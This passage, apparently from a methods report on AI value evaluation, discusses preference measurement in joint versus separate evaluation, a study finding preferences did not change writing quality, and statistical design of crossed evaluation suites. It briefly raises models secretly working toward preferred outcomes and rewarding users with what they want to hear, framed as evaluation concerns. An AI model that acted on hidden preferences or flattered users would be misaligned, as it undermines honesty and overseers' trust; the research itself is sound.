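| Offers a harmful outcome | Names no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7 to 45.3% |

Preferred outcomes made no detectable difference to the quality of the models' writing, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear benefit. A plea for effort improved the writing in 25 of the 28, so the models could write better and the judges could notice. The null result therefore can't be explained by a lack of ability in the models or by judges who missed improvements.

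Larger differences in utility didn't help either. Even an offer to save 1,000 human lives didn't produce better work than a prompt that offered no outcome. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference. The models could have done better, since their writing improved when the prompt urged them to write well.

The models in the study chose between outcomes side by side, but each writing prompt mentioned only one outcome. The experiment therefore used joint evaluation to predict behaviour in something close to separate evaluation. Saving 1,000 people easily beats saving 60 in a direct comparison, but the evaluability hypothesis predicts that a model will treat the two more alike when it sees each one alone.

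Mode is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The difference between saving 1,000 lives and saving nobody should be obvious without a comparison, yet it had no effect on the quality of the writing. Zhou and Ackerman didn't collect separate ratings of the outcomes, so their results can't show whether such ratings would have predicted that quality any better. A follow-up study could easily add them.

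Harmful outcomes did make the writing worse. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that models had probably been trained to avoid. Even after they removed outright refusals, the entries were worse than those written with no outcome at stake. This response to harmful outcomes could be a sign of values or a weaker form of the refusals that training produces.

### What the null result says about prediction

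The same utilities that predicted 94.4% of new choices predicted almost nothing about the quality of writing. An evaluator who judges a measure of values by how well it predicts behaviour therefore has to specify which behaviour. Joint evaluation has a built-in advantage in predicting other pairwise choices, but joint choices appear to be useless for predicting how well a model writes for one cause.

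Quality of work is also a demanding test. A translator who prefers one charity to another may translate equally well for both out of professional habit, which wouldn't show that the translator had no preference. Zhou and Ackerman cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their pattern of refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Giving advice about donations is much more like choosing between outcomes than writing an incident report is.

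Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences which look misaligned are not necessarily a safety concern, because they don't motivate the models. That is reasonable if the worry is that a model secretly works towards outcomes it prefers, but it is less reassuring for models that make decisions. If a hospital asks a model which of two patients to treat first, a preference for one nationality does harm by affecting the choice, whether or not it would also motivate the model to write a better essay. The study also didn't include the most capable models, and Zhou and Ackerman note that preferences could influence behaviour in settings they didn't test.

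### Matching the mode to the use

One practical proposal is to question a model in the mode in which people will use it, because the evaluator wants to know how the model will act and the model's answers depend on the mode. The evaluator then doesn't have to decide what the model's real values are. This adapts Hsee and Zhang's advice that people should choose in the mode in which they will experience the result.

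For many uses, the right mode is easy to identify from the model's task. Separate evaluation suits a model that checks comments for abuse one at a time, while joint evaluation suits a model that recommends one of several flights. The response scale should match the task too, because a model may behave differently when it must accept or reject each applicant than when it rates them.

Other uses mix the modes. Suppose the foundation first has the model rate each programme separately and drops those that score below 8. It then has the model choose between the remaining programmes. Programme A passes the first stage 40% of the time and B passes 70% of the time, independently of each other. When both pass, A wins 80% of the direct comparisons. The chances of getting the grant are:

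A: 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.12 + 0.224 ≈ 34%

B: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.42 + 0.056 ≈ 48%

In the remaining 18% of cases, neither A nor B passes the cutoff. B gets the grant more often, although A usually wins when the model compares them. An evaluator who tested only the final choice would predict the wrong winner, and one who tested only the ratings would miss how much the final choice helps A. The evaluation has to reproduce both stages, including the cutoff.

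A model that works as an agent may read one option, take notes, and read the next an hour later. Like the house hunter who remembers earlier homes, or the models that rated sums of money with their own history in view, it judges each option with some record of the earlier ones. A test with fresh contexts would remove the memory that influences its decisions, and a test that listed every option at once would let it see them together, which it won't be able to do when it works as an agent.

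Testing a model in the mode in which it will be used may not show whether it decides well. If comparison leads a judge to favour confident answers, a matched evaluation will reproduce that bias, but the developer needs some other standard, such as human labels, to recognise it as an error. Using the model in the other mode may fix the problem, just as employers may choose more fairly when they compare candidates instead of assessing each one separately.

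The person who receives the result may also evaluate it in a different mode from the model. Hsee and Zhang point out that lawyers, parents and policymakers compare options on behalf of people who will experience only one. Similarly, a language model that recommends a flat might compare ten, but the tenant will live in one. A matched evaluation would use joint questions and could predict the recommendation correctly, even if the model gave too much weight to a few extra square metres and too little to a noisy street.

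The hardest case is a general-purpose model, because people use it in more ways than a developer can list before release, and no single mode can match all of them. Bernheim and Rangel's rule is most useful here. If the model favours the same option in joint and separate evaluation, the developer can report a preference without naming a use, though other ways of asking might still reverse it. If the two modes disagree, "the model prefers A" is incomplete, and the developer should say that the model prefers A in comparisons and B in separate ratings.

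## How to design an evaluation suite that accounts for mode

A developer who reports that a model prefers A in comparisons but rates B higher separately needs to know that the difference comes from the mode, not from the response scale, the order of the options or chance. Most existing suites can't establish this because each question appears in them in only one way.

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) came closest to a suitable design. It tested 35 model configurations on 5,144 situations from four sets of dilemmas. Each model rated every possible response separately, using one of six phrases ranging from weak to strong endorsement, and also chose between the responses in pairs, in both orders. In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest separate rating to a response about support and financial advice, but a different response won all eight of its pairwise comparisons.

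Only 17 configurations gave enough usable answers to compare the two modes. The median configuration chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, with ties counted as half. The other 27% is hard to explain because the endorsement phrases and the choices are different response scales. Chetvergov and colleagues also collected only one answer to each question, so they couldn't measure how much a model's answers vary when the same question is repeated.

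### The crossed protocol

A better design crosses mode with scale on the same items and repeats every question. For its two programmes, the foundation could collect 20 answers of each of these kinds:

| Question | What the prompt contains | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rating | One programme | 40 |
| Separate rating with a range | One programme and the normal range of patient numbers | 40 |
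| Separate accept-or-reject | One programme | 40 |
| Joint rating | Both programmes, with a request to rate one of them | 40 |
| Joint rating with a range | The same, plus the normal range | 40 |
| Joint choice | Both programmes, with ties allowed | 20 |
| Forced joint choice | Both programmes, with no ties allowed | 20 |

That makes 240 requests for one pair. The joint ratings separate the effect of mode from the effect of scale, and the accept-or-reject question shows whether scale also matters in separate evaluation.

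In the joint rating, the model gives one number per request, because a model that writes two ratings in one reply may adjust the second to fit the first. This also avoids the change of reply format in Marks and Vollberg's list condition. The joint prompt then differs from the separate one mainly in describing a second programme. It is also longer, so a careful team could add some separate prompts that include an irrelevant passage as long as the second programme's description.

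Every separate question needs a fresh context, because the model's answer can differ when the prompt contains even a few other items. Xie and Alanwar found that with five items per prompt, 9 to 16% of decisions on harmful comments and student answers differed from those the model made about the same items alone. Averaging over many batches doesn't fix this, since the majority verdict from 15 random batches still differed from the separate answer for 8.4 to 17.8% of items.

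The separate verdicts weren't always better. When the two differed, the majority verdict matched the human label more often in four of the ten combinations of model and task. Fresh contexts let the team know which mode it has measured, but they don't make a model more accurate.

### Order and ties

Half of the joint prompts should describe programme A first, and the other half programme B. The team should also report A's share for each order, because the average can hide a position effect.

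Won and colleagues recommend reporting the share of questions across the suite that are locked, meaning that the model most often picks the same letter in both orders. The team should compare this share with chance and decide beforehand how to count questions on which the answers split evenly. In each of two conditions, Claude Opus 4.8 split its answers evenly on one dilemma. Counting those dilemmas as locked would have raised the share from 39% to 44% in one condition and from 22% to 28% in the other.

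The joint choice should offer two neutral answers, "equally good" and "it depends". According to *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), a forced choice erases the difference between someone who is indifferent and someone who is torn. Models differed in which neutral answer they gave in *Mind the Gap*, where Gemma-3-4B reported an equal preference in about 70% of cases, while Qwen-3-8B mostly answered that it depends.

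How a team counts ties can change the result. Suppose that in 20 joint choices the model picks A ten times, picks B four times and declares six ties. A's share is 71% if the team drops the ties, 65% if it splits them evenly, and 50% if it counts them all against A. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) compares these three methods on human votes about chatbots. Ties were most common between closely matched chatbots, so dropping them made weak preferences look stronger. Splitting ties evenly is the natural choice for the mode gap because it also splits tied ratings evenly.

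The forced choice is still useful as a comparison. If the model picks A 80% of the time when it has to choose but declares a tie 90% of the time when ties are allowed, its preference for A is probably slight.

Ratings need a scale fine enough to show slight preferences. One speech judge in the study by Huo and colleagues gave 84 to 86% of clips the same score with and without added silence. When it compared the two versions of a clip, it preferred the one with added silence only 6.9% of the time. A team that saw only the scores would have missed this strong preference. A 100-point scale helps somewhat, and so does averaging over the model's probabilities, as TrustJudge does.

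### Adding reference information

The two conditions with a range test whether the modes disagree because the model can't judge a number of patients without something to compare it with. The range has to come from a wider set of programmes than just A and B. A range of 300 to 900 patients would reveal programme B's figure to a model rating A, and the evaluation would no longer be fully separate. A range of 50 to 2,000 would avoid this.

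When an attribute has no natural range, a team can show the model a scored example. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) tests four versions of this with LLM judges: a good example, a bad one, both, or an example from another category. Using both a good and a bad example seems safest, since a single score could act as an anchor. The example from another category is a useful control for whether any extra example would have the same effect.

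The range belongs in both the joint and the separate prompts. If the team added it only to the separate prompts, they couldn't tell whether the range had reduced the effect of mode or had just changed the model's view of programme A.

### Telling a mode gap from chance

Suppose the foundation's model picks A in 80% of 20 joint choices. The team then pairs each separate rating of A with one separate rating of B, and finds that A has the higher rating in 40% of the 20 pairings. The mode gap is 40 points, and its standard error is

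√(0.8 × 0.2 / 20 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 20) = √0.02 ≈ 0.14

or about 14 points. The 95% interval runs from about 12 to 68 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the gap could be small or very large. If the 40% includes some ties that the team split evenly, the standard error is slightly smaller.

Using all 400 possible pairings would give a somewhat more precise estimate, but the pairings reuse the same 40 ratings. A team that treated them as independent would calculate a standard error of 2.4 points for the separate share, instead of the correct figure of about 9.

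The interval should be for the gap between the two shares. By a common method, the 95% intervals for the shares themselves are 58 to 92% and 22 to 61%. These overlap slightly, so someone comparing them by eye might wrongly conclude that the modes agree. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also used simulations to test statistical methods on samples of fewer than 100, and warns against the popular bootstrap intervals, which are based on resampling the data. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for samples smaller than 15.

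Twenty samples per cell are enough to detect the 40-point gap but too few to show how much of it is due to mode. If joint ratings favour A in 65% of pairings, the estimated effect of mode is 25 points with a standard error of 15, so it could be due to chance. The team would need about 59 samples per cell to have an 80% probability of detecting a true effect of 25 points.

Repeating a run within one mode gives a noise baseline. Suppose joint choices favour A in 80% of samples and separate ratings favour A in 40%, and repeating both runs gives 70% and 45%. The 40-point gap between modes in the first runs is more convincing because the results within each mode changed by only 10 and 5 points.

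A team should compare the average gap over many items with the same kind of baseline. If a model had no preference in either mode, so that both true shares were 50%, the measured gaps would still average 12.5 points, ignoring direction. An average gap of 13 points, calculated the same way, would be barely larger than the gap expected by chance.

Joint and separate prompts can't have identical wording, so the team should also measure how much rewording changes the answers within one mode. For Xie and Alanwar's main models, numerical noise alone changed 0.5 to 2.1% of decisions on the two harder tasks. Renaming the item labels or rewording the instruction, whichever had the larger effect, changed 4.2 to 8.4%.

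The wording of the options can matter even more. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote up the qualifications of 102 invented candidates in several styles and had small open-weight models score each résumé separately. Llama 3.1 8B was the best at scoring stronger candidates above weaker ones, but changing the style changed 29.6% of its results for pairs of candidates, including changes between a tie and a win. Separate evaluation removes position effects, but the scores can still depend on wording.

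### Correcting for many items

A suite that tests 40 pairs at the 5% level will probably produce some significant gaps by chance. If the modes agreed perfectly, the team would expect two false positives on average, and with independent tests there would be an 87% chance of at least one.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each pair would need a p-value below 0.05 / 40 = 0.00125. The 40-point gap has a p-value of about 0.005, so it would no longer be significant. According to *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), this correction for 40 comparisons multiplies the necessary sample by about 2.11. A 40-point gap would then need about 42 samples per cell instead of 20.

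The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the gaps the team reports, not the chance of having any. The team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

p ≤ (position in the list / number of tests) × 0.05

It then reports that gap and every gap before it in the list. With 40 tests, the limit for the fourth p-value is 0.005, so the 40-point gap would pass if at least three other pairs had smaller p-values. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses this method for its many tests of each model's preferences. Chetvergov and colleagues used it for exploratory results and a stricter correction for their planned main claims, which seems sensible.

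To make a claim about the model in general, a team has to account for differences between items. Twenty answers about each of 30 pairs are not 600 independent observations. If the mode gap has a standard deviation of 25 points across the 30 pairs, the standard error of the average gap is 25 / √30 ≈ 4.6 points. Treating all the answers as independent could give about 2.6 points. *evalci* (2026) cites work by Miller in which correct standard errors were sometimes more than three times as large as those people usually report.

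More items also help with the test of reference information, which is noisy because it compares two gaps. If the range shrinks the foundation's gap between joint and separate ratings from 25 points to 5, the standard error of that 20-point change is about 22 points. That error is too large to tell from one pair whether the range made a difference, so the test needs an average over dozens of pairs.

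### What it costs

Rating each of 40 options once takes 40 separate prompts. The options form 780 pairs, so asking about every pair in both orders takes 1,560 joint prompts. Collecting 20 separate ratings of each option takes 800 requests, while collecting 20 joint choices for each pair, ten in each order, takes 15,600.

The difference is this large only when every option is compared with every other. Three of the four sets of dilemmas in *STONIC* have two possible responses per situation, so each mode needs two requests. The fourth has five, so separate evaluation needs five requests and joint evaluation needs 20.

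A crossed design takes more requests, and how many more depends on what the team already runs. A team that runs all 15,600 joint choices can add separate ratings with about 5% more requests. Adding separate ratings with a range, and joint ratings for 50 of the pairs, brings the total increase to 3,600 requests, or 23%. The relative increase is larger for a team that has only separate ratings and adds joint evaluation, but 20 joint choices for each of 50 pairs take only 1,000 requests.

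Fifty pairs are enough to estimate the average mode gap if the team picks them at random before it sees any results. The team could also screen many pairs with 20 samples and collect new samples for the ones that seem to reverse. The new samples should replace the old ones in the final estimate, because the largest gaps in a first round are usually partly due to chance.

Other ways to save money, such as sorting algorithms, work less well here. Sorting needs far fewer comparisons, on the order of N log N for N options according to *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025), or roughly 200 for 40 options. But pairwise preferences can contain cycles, as *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) notes, and sorting skips many of the comparisons that would reveal them.

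Comparing every option with a single anchor also takes fewer comparisons than comparing all pairs. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), ranking 22 models took 16,500 comparisons per judge with one anchor and 173,250 with all pairs. For a study of mode, though, the anchor is a problem because it determines what the model compares each option with.

Separate evaluation can also be expensive when every prompt repeats long instructions. Many providers charge less for text they have recently processed and stored, a feature called caching. Suppose the instructions take 5,000 tokens, each item takes 100, and cached text costs a tenth of the normal price. Xie and Alanwar's formula gives these costs per item, ignoring the model's output and the initial cost of storing the text:

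| | Cost in normal-price tokens |
|---|---|
| One item per prompt, no caching | 5,000 + 100 = 5,100 |
| One item per prompt, with caching | 0.1 × 5,000 + 100 = 600 |
| 25 items per prompt, no caching | 5,000 / 25 + 100 = 300 |

Caching removes most of the extra computation, as long as the instructions come before the item. Value questions usually have short instructions, so repeating them takes little computation even without caching.

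### Judging answers without an answer key

A suite can measure the mode gap precisely and still leave the team unsure whether either set of answers is any good. Economists have faced a similar problem for decades when they ask people what clean rivers or other goods without a market price are worth. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling apply the economists' framework to language models. These are its concepts, with examples of how the foundation might use them:

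| Concept | Question about a language model | Example for the foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | Does the prompt ask the intended question, and could the model be recalling a known test? | Is it clear what "should get the grant" means? |
| Theoretical validity | Do answers respond to what should matter and ignore what shouldn't? | Does A do at least as well if it treats 1,800 patients instead of 900? |
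| Convergent validity | Do different prompts, formats and scoring methods give the same conclusion? | Do joint and separate evaluation favour the same programme? |
| Criterion validity | Do the model's actions match its answers? | Does it favour the same programme when it handles the whole application? |
| Reliability | Are results stable across samples, reruns and model versions? | Does a second run give similar shares? |
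| Incentive compatibility | Does the setup reward telling users what they want to hear? | Does the answer change if the director says she likes B? |
| Consequentiality | Does the model behave differently if it believes the stakes are real? | Does the answer change if the money will go out tomorrow? |

Alexander and Kling tried part of this framework with the water-quality survey. They combined three kinds of improvement with three regions, ten tax levels and three household incomes, and asked each of the six models for ten votes on every combination, a total of 16,200 votes. Before the second of two rounds, they recorded their predictions for the tests of income and of the full study region.

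The most basic test of theoretical validity is whether support falls as the tax rises. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini largely failed it, and GPT-4o mini voted yes 87% of the time at $3,000 a year. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to the tax when the policy covered a distant watershed, but voted yes at almost any tax when it covered the household's own watershed. At a household income of $75,000 and the highest tax, support fell to 0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 8% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

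A larger region should also be worth at least as much as a local watershed inside it. Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every such comparison that Alexander and Kling could score, while Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o together valued the larger region less in five of eight comparisons. Other tests were easier. In 69 comparisons, the models never valued a policy less at a higher income, though they passed many of these by default because the value was above the highest tax offered.

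These failures may partly reflect a model's tendency to pick the second answer or to say yes, either of which would produce the same flat results. The prompt always listed "No" before "Yes", and Alexander and Kling hadn't yet swapped the order.

The tests of convergent validity went less well. In an earlier round, Alexander and Kling asked the four older models for the highest tax the household should pay. Haiku's typical answers were between $575 and $1,650, but it later voted yes every time at $3,000 for a household with a lower income. GPT-4o mini's answers conflicted in a similar way. Letting the models reason before naming a figure raised Haiku's answers 2.8-fold and GPT-4o's 2.3-fold. Sonnet 5's values were about four times, and Terra's about six times, those of the people who took the original survey.

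### Agreement between modes

Alexander and Kling showed the model one policy at a time in both of their formats, so they tested agreement between response scales. Agreement between modes also tests convergent validity, because joint and separate evaluation should rank the options in much the same way if both measure how much a model values each option.

Noise limits how well the two can agree, so the team needs to know how well each mode agrees with itself. Suppose that two runs of joint evaluation give rankings of 40 options with a correlation of 0.90, and two runs of separate evaluation give a correlation of 0.80. Even if the modes measured exactly the same thing, a standard formula puts the expected correlation between them at about

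√(0.90 × 0.80) ≈ 0.85

A correlation of 0.82 between the modes would be about as high as possible given the noise, while 0.60 would suggest that they measure partly different things.

The same items can also test whether the response scale affects the results. In *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026), GPT-5.4 played 50 characters and chose between three ways of handling emotions at work. When a rating of each strategy replaced the choice, every significant link between personality and strategy kept its direction. This suggests that the direction of these links doesn't depend on the response scale, but the model seems to have seen all three strategies in both versions, so the experiment provides little evidence about mode.

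Agreement between the two modes doesn't prove that an evaluation is valid. A model that always favoured the programme with the longer description would rank programmes the same way in both modes. Alexander and Kling point out that a model could also pass their tests with a simple rule, such as a fixed share of household income with a discount for distance.

When the two modes disagree, they aren't measuring exactly the same thing, but the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. The theoretical tests can help the team find out. The team can double programme A's patients, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether A ever does worse in either mode. It can also lengthen a programme's description without adding information, which shouldn't make the programme do better. If separate ratings ignore the extra patients and joint choices respond to them, the team has a reason to trust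 the joint choices about patients.

### Choosing a headline and reporting the results

The team should choose its headline mode before it sees any results, so that it can't pick the mode that makes the model look better. The headline result should match the intended use in both mode and response scale. If the model will pick one programme from a shortlist, for example, the headline result should be its choice in joint evaluation.

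A report needs results from both modes in its main section when the model has no single intended use, or when the claim is about what the model values in general. It also needs both when the model favours different options in the two modes, even if the intended use is clear, because other developers may use the model differently. When the intended use is clear and the model favours the same options in both modes, results from the second mode can go in an appendix.

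For the foundation's two programmes, the results might look like this, with ties split evenly:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| **Headline: joint choice of A, ties allowed** | 80% |
| With A first, with A second | 90%, 70% |
| Equal, "it depends", refused | 0, 0, 0 of 20 |
| Joint rating of A above B | 65% |
| Separate rating of A above B | 40%, including 20% ties |
| The same two ratings with a range | 65%, 60% |
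| Mode gap, joint choice against separate rating | 40 points (12 to 68) |
| Mode gap, ratings only | 25 points (−5 to 55) |
| Difference between repeated runs | 10 points joint, 5 points separate |

Someone reading only the headline would learn that the model prefers programme A. The rest of the table shows that A scores lower in separate ratings, and that the evidence for an effect of mode alone is still weak.

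The table should also give the number of samples and the correction for multiple tests. It should count unusable answers separately, because treating them as neutral would make a model look more balanced than it is. Chetvergov and colleagues excluded such answers and drew no conclusion about a configuration unless at least 80% of its answers were usable in each set of dilemmas. If an LLM judge sorted free-text answers into categories, people should label some of the same answers so that the team can correct for the judge's errors. Arawjo found that statistical tests on raw judge scores can produce false positives even when the judge agrees closely with people.

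Finally, the report has to identify the exact model version, the software that sent the requests, the language of the prompts and the reasoning setting. It should also say how often the model reasoned, since the setting alone doesn't determine this. Won and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8, given the same 18 dilemmas and the same reasoning setting in both languages, reasoned before 562 of 720 answers in English but only 150 of 717 in Korean.
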